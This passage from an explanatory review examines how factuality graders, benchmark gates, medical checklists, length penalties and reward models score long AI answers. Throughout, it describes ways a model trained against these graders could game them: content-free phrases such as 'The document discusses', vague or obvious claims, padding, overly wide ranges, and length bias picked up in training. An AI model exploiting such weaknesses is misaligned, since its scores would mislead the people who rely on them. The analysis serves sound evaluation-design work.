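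Several ways of gaming CORE still work. CORE uses the weights to choose claims, but then counts each chosen claim equally, so "Born in the late nineteenth century" scores as much as the full date if the answer doesn't also give the date. The list H also covers only what is true of anyone. "Earhart's aeroplanes had wings" would get a high weight because few people have owned an aeroplane with wings, although it is obvious to anyone who has just read that she was an aviator. CORE can filter out true but off-topic claims by multiplying each weight by a relevance judgement of 0 or 1, but this judgement is only as good as the model that makes it. CORE also adjusts only precision, so an answer with a single safe and mildly surprising claim still gets 100%. Computing F1@K from only the claims that survive the filter would fix this last problem, but would bring back the problem of choosing K.

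### Phrases with no factual content

Some graders score how well a summary agrees with its source document without splitting the text into claims. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether text with no content could raise the scores of six such graders. In the highest-scoring summaries, they found unusually common word pairs such as "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence that only asserts that the summary agrees with the document.

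Phrases such as "The document discusses" scored more than 0.2 points higher on their own than real summaries did on four of the six programs, which score from 0 to 1. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. This often raised scores more than switching from small models such as Llama-7B to large ones such as GPT-4. In one hand-picked case, the program MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has "structural memory", and 0.49 to the same claim followed by "The document discusses."

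Ramprasad and Wallace argue that such odd input is a fair test, even if nobody designed these programs for it, because developers present the programs as suitable for any pair of document and summary. The weakness also matters to anyone who trains a model against such a program, since training can exploit it.

A grader that first extracts verifiable claims, as VeriScore does, has some protection against phrases like "the document discusses", which contain nothing to extract. Asking a general language model for the verdict also helps. The phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini, the only one of the six graders that worked this way. However, it relies partly on outside knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts, along with one summary that matched the altered document and one that matched the real facts. The model preferred the summary that the document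 did not support in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. A summarizer could therefore occasionally gain by stating common knowledge that its source contradicts.

Ramprasad and Wallace also added an irrelevant sentence from the source to summaries that contained an error. Most of the programs, though not GPT-4o-mini, raised the summaries' scores at least as much as they did when the error was corrected. Claim-based precision also rises, because the added sentence is a supported claim. Extracting claims keeps empty phrases from raising a score, but it doesn't stop irrelevant facts from doing so.

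### Weighting claims by what they rule out

To make vagueness costly, a grader has to give a vague claim less credit than a specific one. Goren and colleagues needed such a measure for their method of replacing uncertain claims with less specific ones, because they wanted to know how much information each replacement lost. Their formula puts a number on how far a claim narrows the set of things it could be about. If E is the set of all things of the same type as the subject, and E_c is the set of those for which the claim is true, the information in claim c is

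I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|,

where the bars mean the number of members. A claim that is true of everything in E scores 0, and a claim that is true of only one thing scores 1.

Their example is "Alan Turing was born in London". The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so the claim's information score is 1 − log(20,313)/log(12,352,844), or about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores about 0.28. Replacing London with England lowers the score by nearly a third. "Alan Turing is a person" scores 0 because it fits everyone in the count.

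This is closely related to CORE's weight. If P is the share of E for which the claim is true, the formula equals −log P / log|E|, which is the same logarithm rescaled so that the maximum is 1. CORE asks a model to estimate the probability, while Goren and colleagues count entries in a database. More importantly, CORE's weights only determine which claims a grader checks, whereas Goren and colleagues add up the information in all the distinct claims, so a vague claim adds less to the total.

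A score could give each supported claim credit equal to its information, and give unsupported claims nothing. If a model were 95% sure the answer was England, its expected credit for saying so would be 0.26. Answering London would have a higher expected credit only if the model were at least 67% sure of London. This score would therefore reward a model for giving the broader answer unless it was confident enough in the specific one. The threshold would depend on how much rarer the specific claim is, and a designer who wanted fewer errors would still need to penalize wrong claims.

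The measure doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. If Turing had been born in Leeds, "born in London" would still score 0.39, so a grader must apply the measure only to supported claims. The measure also doesn't account for relevance. A unique but useless fact, such as a person's passport number, gets the maximum score of 1, so a model scored on this measure alone would do best by listing such facts. Overlapping claims may also earn credit twice. "Born in London" and "born in England" together score 0.67 unless the grader notices that the first implies the second. CORE's rule would catch this overlap.

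The Wikidata counts are rough. Goren and colleagues compared the Wikidata figures with those of an AI model that searched the web, using 500 claims. The two sets of information values correlated at 0.75 but were within 0.05 of each other for only about half of the claims. A human annotator agreed almost perfectly with the AI model on a sample of 100, so gaps in Wikidata are probably the main source of error. A property that few entries list looks rarer than it is, so a model trained against the database could learn which facts Wikidata records poorly.

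### Ranges for numerical answers

For dates and quantities, a grader can measure vagueness directly as the width of a range. The *interval score*, which *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) attributes to Gneiting and Raftery, charges for width and for missing the truth:

cost = width + (2/α) · distance from the range to the true value.

The distance is zero if the range contains the truth, and lower costs are better. The designer chooses α, the share of ranges that may miss. With α at 0.1, which calls for 90% ranges, each year by which a range misses costs 20 points. If an event took place in 1863, three possible answers cost the following:

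| Answer | Width | Missed by | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1850 to 1870" | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| "1850 to 1860" | 10 | 3 years | 10 + 20 · 3 = 70 |
| "1858" | 0 | 5 years | 0 + 20 · 5 = 100 |

A narrower range around 1863 would have had an even lower penalty, but the model has to choose its range before it knows the truth, so it can only control its average penalty. Suppose its range ends in 1870 and it believes there is a 10% chance that the event came later. Moving the end to 1871 adds 1 point for width but removes 20 points if the event did come later, or 2 points on average, so the model should widen the range. If the chance of a later date is only 2%, the extra year still adds 1 point but removes only 0.4 on average, so the model should narrow the range instead.

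The two effects balance when the chance of a later date is α/2, here 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. The range with the lowest average penalty therefore leaves 5% of the model's probability on each side, which matches the definition in *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025). A range that is wider or narrower than the model's real uncertainty has a higher expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

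The interval score can also be applied to the estimates of the number of United Nations members, where 90% of people preferred "140–150" to "50–300" although the truth was 159. With α at 0.1, the narrow range gets a penalty of 10 + 20 · 9 = 190 and the wide one gets 250, so the narrow range scores better, in line with most people's preference. With α at 0.05, the narrow range's penalty rises to 370 and the wide range scores better. The designer still has to choose a weight, but can do so by deciding how often a range may miss.

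A proper scoring rule guarantees only that a model can't gain by misreporting its uncertainty about a given question. It doesn't stop the model from choosing easy questions. In a free-form answer, a model could lower its average penalty by adding numbers nobody doubts, such as the number of hours in a day, so the examiner has to specify which quantities count.

Very wide answers also need care. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) computes the average only over ranges of finite width and reports the share of infinite ones separately. That is sensible if readers look at both figures, but training a model on the average alone would reward it for answering "at any time" whenever a question was hard. Units matter too, because an error of 20 is small for the height of a mountain in metres and enormous for a number of children. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018),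 which uses a version of the score to train human forecasters, therefore divides widths and distances by a constant, though someone has to choose that constant for each kind of quantity.

### Gates that reject evasive answers

Most answers are not numerical, and weighing every claim in a long text is laborious. An easier defence is a gate, which rejects answers that don't address the request before a grader checks their accuracy. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a benchmark of 1,719 requests, each about an accompanying document. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports all of its claims.

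A rule this strict encourages evasion. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims passes 90% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 67% of the time. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document fully supports that reply, which gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

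The gate uses three language models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each lists the instructions in the request, compares the answer with a baseline answer, and rates the answer as having no issues, minor issues or major issues in following the instructions. An answer is ineligible, and counts as inaccurate, only if all three models find major issues. The gate lowered the nine tested models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, falling from 85.8% to 82.9% and from first place to second. The order of the seven models below the top two stayed the same.

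The small effect might mean that few answers were evasive, but the judges also seem to be lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 450 answers that people had labelled. If the error rates refer to spotting ineligible answers, which would fit how rarely the gate rejects anything, Claude missed 63% of them, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. Since all three must agree to reject an answer, the gate must miss at least 81%. It also wrongly rejects at most 5% of good answers. Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity so that the benchmark would mainly measure accuracy while still removing the worst answers. That seems reasonable for comparing finished models, but a model trained against this gate would only need to satisfy the most lenient judge. Beyond that point, extra detail adds risk without raising the score, so the best answer under the rule is the shortest one that gets through.

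A gate can be stricter if people specify what an answer must contain. For each question about an image, *The FACTS Leaderboard* has human annotators list the essential facts. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers those facts and doesn't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. Trivia and repetition don't improve coverage because they add no essential facts, and extra detail can hurt. One answer covered all four essential facts about a mural but failed because it also described the artist's signature, with the wrong colour and position.

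The two verdicts reveal different habits, at least among the models of late 2025:

| Model | Covers the essential facts | Contradicts nothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

Gemini and GPT-5 end up with similar scores, although Gemini more often included what the user needed and GPT-5 more often avoided errors. The accuracy test checks for contradictions rather than support, so an invented claim that nobody can check against the image or common knowledge may pass. The coverage test is also lax, since the developers set the automatic judge's cut-off at half of the essential facts.

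### Checklists and the price of length

A checklist gives an answer partial credit, while a gate only passes or fails it. The best-known example of a checklist is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. It drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Introducing HealthBench*. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks which ones the answer meets. The score is the total points of the criteria met, including the negative ones, divided by the total positive points available (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

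Under a physician's checklist, obvious or repeated claims add no points unless they are listed, and a vague claim fails a criterion that calls for a specific one. But text outside the list loses no points. An extra sentence with probability q of meeting a criterion worth a points, and probability r of triggering one that deducts b points, raises the expected score whenever q·a is greater than r·b. Criteria that reward content are more common than those that penalize it. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applies physicians' checklists and HealthBench's grader to Google's AI Overviews, 28,962 of the 41,180 criteria described content to show, and the rest described content to avoid. A model that mentions every possible diagnosis and precaution will therefore tend to score well.

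*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises any negative score to zero, so an answer already at zero could include harmful advice without scoring any lower. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) avoids this problem by letting single conversations score below zero.

HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinical work, puts a price on length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula. If s is the score on a scale from 0 to 1 and ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, the adjusted score is

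s − c · (ℓ − 2,000),

with c at 0.0000294. On a scale of 100, every 500 characters cost 1.47 points. The report also applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations, with a higher price of 3.92 points per 500 characters. To put the lower price in perspective, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores on HealthBench Professional of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for answers written by physicians. About 1,500 characters would cost as much as the gap between them.

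Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.25, against 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed's answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Without the adjustment, the scores would be roughly 41.7 for KMed and 38.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, putting KMed almost 3 points ahead instead of 16 behind. KMed's developers had not restricted the length of its answers in training.

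The size of a length penalty can be estimated from data. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), following the example of HealthBench Professional, compares answers written at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much the score rises with length, then subtracts that amount, 5.8 points per 1,000 characters. This is easier to defend than a penalty picked by hand. But the estimate is an average, and some of what longer answers gain must come from useful content. The adjustment subtracts the same amount from a thorough answer and a rambling one of the same length.

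An average length penalty is also too small to deter well-aimed guesses. Suppose a checklist offers 40 positive points, and a model could add a 150-character sentence that might meet a criterion worth 5. On HealthBench Professional, the response would lose 0.44 points out of 100 for the added length, and meeting the criterion would add 12.5. If no negative criterion applies, adding the sentence raises the expected score whenever its chance of meeting the criterion is above 3.5%. With the larger penalty on HealthBench Hard, the break-even chance is still only about 9%.

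The formula gives credit for every character below 2,000, so an empty answer that met no criteria would receive 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes adjusting every grade and clipping only the final average, which would preserve this credit. A model that can answer well would rarely gain by leaving an answer empty, but on the hardest questions an empty answer could score best.

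Developers already take length penalties into account. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system built from several cooperating models, whose answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 4,383 characters. The developers instructed it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, to cut preambles and transitions, and never to drop doses, test thresholds or warning signs. The average fell to 2,789 characters, which reduced the penalty by about 4.7 points. If the answers kept their content, this is what the penalty's designers wanted. But the developers also found that answers below 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47 against 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, because they left out key content.

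Another option is to make length one of the criteria on the checklist. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on a Chinese online medical service that limits the length of doctors' messages, includes a case-specific length limit among its criteria. Such a limit reflects what the setting requires and doesn't reward a model for saying nothing. However, a model loses no points for extra text below the limit, and once it exceeds the limit, it loses no further points for adding more.

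## Why longer answers contain more errors

Obvious truths can make an answer longer without making it less accurate, but adding real detail usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by asking GPT-4o to write about the same subjects at different lengths.

### Precision from 100 to 500 words

Their grader, BAFE, splits an answer into claims and compares each one with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, a model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense by itself, and the program runs one Google search for it. Only claims that fail both checks count as errors, so a true claim can still pass if the first page omits it. For example, the Wikipedia page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's own page does. On 786 claims labelled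 by three people, BAFE agreed with the majority 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore.

The prompts were for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. For each subject, the prompts differed only in an added instruction that set the length at around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Factual precision for biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

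The number of errors grows much faster than the error rate. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one, and the share that is wrong is 1.7 times as large, so it has about 8.6 times as many errors. On the same assumption, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words are right. Some of the measured decline in accuracy may come from the grader, since evidence for obscure claims is harder to find even when they are true.

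### Three explanations

Zhao and colleagues considered three reasons why precision might fall:

- Errors breed errors, because the model builds on its earlier mistakes.
- A long text is harder to continue accurately, whatever it contains.
- The model runs out of facts it knows well and turns to ones it is less sure of. They call this *facts exhaustion*.

They tested all three on biographies. To test the first, they marked each claim as right or wrong and measured how well one error predicted a later one. The correlation was only about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. They also changed facts in the opening sentence, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose from 90.8% to 91.2% across everything after the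 opening sentence.

To test the second explanation, the researchers asked for a section on the person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career, and graded only the career section. When the early-life section grew from about 100 to 400 words, precision in the career section fell from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly as that section grew.

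In the third test, GPT-4o wrote 400 words, either all on one topic or split evenly between two. Once the answers were pooled, both versions covered the same topics equally. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the answer was split. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Zhao and colleagues favour exhaustion as the explanation because precision changed much only in this test, and it changed in the predicted direction for every pair of topics.

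The evidence that longer answers contain more errors because the model runs out of knowledge is good but indirect, since nobody observed which facts the model knew. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, but in a 100-word version it wrote that he served from February 2010. The model could evidently produce a different date, so it hadn't simply run out of knowledge.

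### When errors do spread

Experiments on other tasks give the first two explanations more support. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) used tasks with a single correct long answer. In one, a model swaps A with T and C with G throughout a DNA sequence. A model can't run out of facts on this task, yet average precision was only 37.8%. Across the benchmark, models were more accurate early in an answer than later.

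To find out why, Amit and colleagues edited a model's earlier output in the DNA task, correcting wrong letters or introducing errors, and had the model regenerate a later letter. Errors in the earlier output made the later letter less likely to be right. The accuracy of the whole preceding sequence mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Length also reduced accuracy independently of earlier errors, but 95% of that reduction had occurred by the 67th letter. These results don't contradict the biography tests. In a repetitive task, the model probably treats its earlier output as examples to imitate, so it can learn a wrong rule from many wrong letters, but it learns much less from a wrong birth date.

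An early error can still shape a factual answer. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced an early wrong fact with the right one and had three open models continue. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But inserting a different wrong fact helped about as much, so the later errors can't be due only to the first fact being false. The original fact may have led the model into a particular false story. Nearly all the original answers had later errors, so some of the improvement may also have come just from generating the text again.

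The strongest evidence that exhaustion doesn't fully explain the errors comes from ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They asked 16 small open models the same factual questions separately and in groups of five. All but the two smallest models were more accurate when the questions came separately. If a model states a fact correctly when asked for it alone but gets it wrong in a longer answer, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the error.

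Accuracy in the grouped answers fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. Part of this fall may be due to the questions, since a language model wrote them from Wikipedia articles and may have started with the best-known facts. Accuracy also rose to 57% after four right answers in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. Half of the topics were popular and half obscure, and a model that was more accurate on some topics than others would produce such streaks even without the momentum that ul Islam and colleagues infer.

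Evidence on where errors fall within an answer is mixed. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors cluster near the end of long summaries, even though the model is given the source document. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of the answers it examined. Exhaustion therefore seems the best explanation for the errors in GPT-4o's biographies, but weaker models and other tasks have additional problems.

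### The best place to stop

If a model states the facts it is surest of first, each added claim is less reliable than the last, and at some point adding another lowers the score. The start of GPT-4o's biographies roughly fits this pattern, with 97% of claims supported in the first sentence and 92% in the second.

Suppose a model could make ten claims about a person, and its confidence in them is 98%, 95%, 92%, 85%, 75%, 65%, 45%, 35%, 20% and 10%. If these confidences are accurate, the best stopping point under each score is as follows:

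| Score | Claims in the best answer | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision alone | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 point if right, −9 if wrong | 3 | 0.15 |
| 1 point if right, −1 if wrong | 6 | 0.9 |
| F1@K with K at 5 | 6 | 0.9 |
| F1@K with K at 10 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Number of supported claims | 10 | 3.8 |

Precision falls with every claim after the first. One penalty stops the model from adding claims when its confidence drops below 90%, and the other when it drops below 50%. With K at 10, F1@K still rewards adding the eighth claim, which has 35% confidence, because the break-even confidence at that point is 33%.

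The same reasoning applies to the results of Zhao and colleagues. If the extra claims in a 500-word biography are right about 89.5% of the time, the longer biography scores higher under a penalty of one point per error, and also under F1@K with a high K. With a penalty of nine points, the two lengths score about the same. Lower precision alone is therefore not enough reason to prefer the shorter answer.

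Real answers don't always put the surest facts first. A biography usually follows the order of events, so cutting it short removes the end of the person's life, even if the model knows that part well. To get the best score, a model has to leave out its least certain claims wherever they appear. As the two-topic test shows, it could also raise its precision by changing the subject, but that wouldn't help a user who wanted 400 words on someone's early life.

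### Reasoning models

Comparisons between models can give the opposite result, because a better model may write more and still make fewer mistakes. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The paper attributes this to ability rather than length. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most, about 2,320. Much of the extra text was headings, undisputed points and background that the question didn't require.

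Models that reason at length before answering allow a closer comparison, because developers often release a similar model without this reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared two such pairs from around early 2025. The reasoning model QwQ 32B made more supported claims than Qwen 2.5 32B but at lower precision, so their ranking under F1@K depends on K. DeepSeek-R1 was worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, with 27.0 supported claims against 30.7 and precision of 44.7% against 55.0%. More detail can't account for DeepSeek-R1's lower precision. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers trained the reasoning models mainly on mathematics and programming and neglected factual accuracy.

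What QwQ gained from its extra claims depended heavily on the prompts:

| Prompts | Qwen 2.5 32B: supported claims, precision | QwQ 32B: supported claims, precision |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 33.8, 73.6% | 42.8, 56.7% |
| Biographies | 10.1, 26.5% | 10.7, 15.5% |
| FACTORY (hard prompts) | 8.9, 22.6% | 8.8, 13.9% |

On LongFact, where both models did best, QwQ produced nine more supported claims than Qwen. On the hard prompts, it produced no more supported claims than Qwen, so its additional claims only added errors. This fits the exhaustion explanation, although the two models differ in more than answer length.

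OpenAI described a similar trade-off in its reasoning model o3 in April 2025: o3 made more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones. Its next generation did better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results for prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web access:

| Model | Reasons at length | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per answer |
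|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 12.9% | 6.8 |
| o3 | Yes | 12.7% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | No | 9.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 4.5% | 7.2 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 beat the other version on both measures. A language model graded the answers and agreed with people on 75% of claims, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

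Results without web access are also useful, because web access could hide differences in what the models know. On LongFact questions about specific things such as people and places, 7.9% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 1.4% for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1% for GPT-4o, according to the Nature article reposted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*. OpenAI reports only error rates for this test, so the models may have written different amounts. Still, the large drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking suggests that reasoning models don't have to be less accurate.

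Newer results are similar, though for a different task. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Mini, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 on questions that assume a claim that may be false. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 2–11%, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims when the questions presupposed them most strongly.

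### Wordiness and uncertainty

A model can also give a longer answer because it is unsure of the one fact it needs. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this *verbosity compensation*. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted an answer as verbose if it had more than three tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama 3 70B was the most concise model, with 14% verbose answers. GPT-4o averaged 29%, ranging from 15% to 50% across the five sets of questions.

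Some of the verbose answers were vague and others were lists of guesses. One model, asked how large a dataset was, answered "It is very large" instead of 3,029. When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, the model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes.

Verbose answers contained less of the correct wording, with recall 12 points lower on average, even though a longer answer has more chances to include the right words. Statistical measures of the models' uncertainty also rose with answer length.

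These results show only a correlation, because Zhang and colleagues didn't vary a model's certainty and measure how its answers changed. Some questions may be hard to answer in a phrase, which could raise both length and measured uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when no informative first word stands out, the model picks a safe one, such as a word from the question, and then needs more words to finish the sentence. This explanation is plausible but rests on a few examples. Researchers could test it by supplying the missing fact for a random half of the questions and checking whether those answers became shorter.

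Uncertainty is probably not the only cause of long answers. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, and the typical excess length varied about tenfold between models. Models commonly surrounded a one-line command with explanations. Uncertainty seems an unlikely reason when the command is simple, and a preference for longer answers learned in training is more plausible.

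## Why preference models reward length

People can train a chatbot to write long answers without meaning to reward length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, in a survey that never mentioned length. Yet when several models answered the same prompt, features such as length and formatting tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the surveyed qualities did. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight.

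The preference for longer answers can be slight. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen answers averaged only about three words longer than the rejected ones. Even so, the effect can be large once a reward model has learned from that preference and another model has trained against the reward model.

### How training magnifies a small preference

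Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed the bias through each stage of training. They used three sets of comparisons:

- WebGPT: people chose between long answers to general questions.
- Stack: the pairs came from the technical forum Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counted as better.
- RLCD: a language model wrote the better and worse replies from different instructions, so nobody compared them.

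For each set, they trained a reward model and then used it to train a version of Llama-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The win rates in the table are against the same model before reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
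| Average tokens per answer, before → after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the WebGPT comparisons, the longer answer won only slightly more than half the time. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated strongly with length, and the model trained on those scores more than doubled the length of its answers.

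To estimate how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. Gains within a band can't have much to do with length, so they attributed the rest to the shift towards longer answers. The within-band share of 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When they kept the model closer to its starting point, that share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

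The reward model relies heavily on length, even though length predicts the winner only 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the model ranked each training pair. For most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, so it had learned little about which answer was better. It became confident mainly about pairs in which the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually ranked the longer answer higher. A reward model can detect length easily, but it often cannot check whether an answer is accurate.

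They also tried removing the imbalance from the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that most of its accuracy had come from length (though having less data may also have lowered it). On Stack, accuracy fell to 61.9% and the correlation with length disappeared. A model trained with this reward model wrote shorter answers than before training, 148 tokens instead of 203, and beat the model from standard training in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62, so it does not always remove the bias.

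The last row of the table comes from the most striking experiment. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Nothing in this reward depends on what the answer says, yet the resulting models did about as well as those from standard training.

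The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models that simulate human preferences, and they may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%, while the model trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, and so pushed the model towards more descriptive writing. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

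These experiments used one small model from 2023, so the exact shares may not carry over to current systems. They do show that a rising win rate is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length.

### When length carries information

Longer answers often tell the reader more, so length isn't simply a spurious signal. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that the quality a judge perceives is roughly the sum of two parts. *Desirability* is the chance that the judge finds the answer acceptable, which depends on correctness, consistency and tone but not on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of content in the answer that can't be predicted from the question.

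To test this, they gave GPT-4 the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a common test of chatbots, and had it compare different versions of its own answers. Answers repeated to triple their length, with no new information, lost to the originals more often than they won, and so did answers padded with broad, unrelated details. Repetition can raise factual precision when a grader fails to remove duplicates, but it doesn't seem to improve a judge's rating of overall quality.

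Adding relevant detail raised the win rate. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers that GPT-4 wrote under instructions to be thorough beat its ordinary answers 65.8% of the time, while those written under instructions to be concise won only 16.0%. When 25 people who work in technology or research judged the answers, the win rates were 61.6% and 10.8%. They chose the concise answers even less often than GPT-4 did, so at least on these prompts, the preference for detail wasn't an error peculiar to machines.

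Reward models follow the same pattern. Hu and colleagues scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten widely used reward models, and all ten ranked the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest.

The benefit of length has a limit. GPT-4 also wrote answers in five length ranges, which then competed with its ordinary answers of about 364 words:

| Requested length | Average words | Win rate |
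|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 words | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 words | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 words | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 | 67.0% |

Information mass kept rising in the last range while the win rate fell. If the two-part account is right, desirability must have dropped. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

They also found that preference training can improve answers as well as lengthen them. DPO lengthened the answers of TÜLU 2 70B, an open model, from 184 to 267 words and raised its win rate by 8.3 points. Against reference answers of similar length, the gain was still 7.0 points, so length explains much less of it than it did on WebGPT.

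This account is weak on honesty because entropy doesn't depend on truth. An invented figure for Amelia Earhart's flying hours is as unpredictable as the real one, so it adds about as much information mass. Correctness is part of desirability, but an error counts against a response only if the judge notices it. A judge who can't check the details may therefore give a guess the same credit as a fact.

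*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer but tended to be worse on safety-critical quality. The judges' preferences were therefore a poor guide to which answers were safe, though the association doesn't prove that length misled them.

### Padded and vague answers

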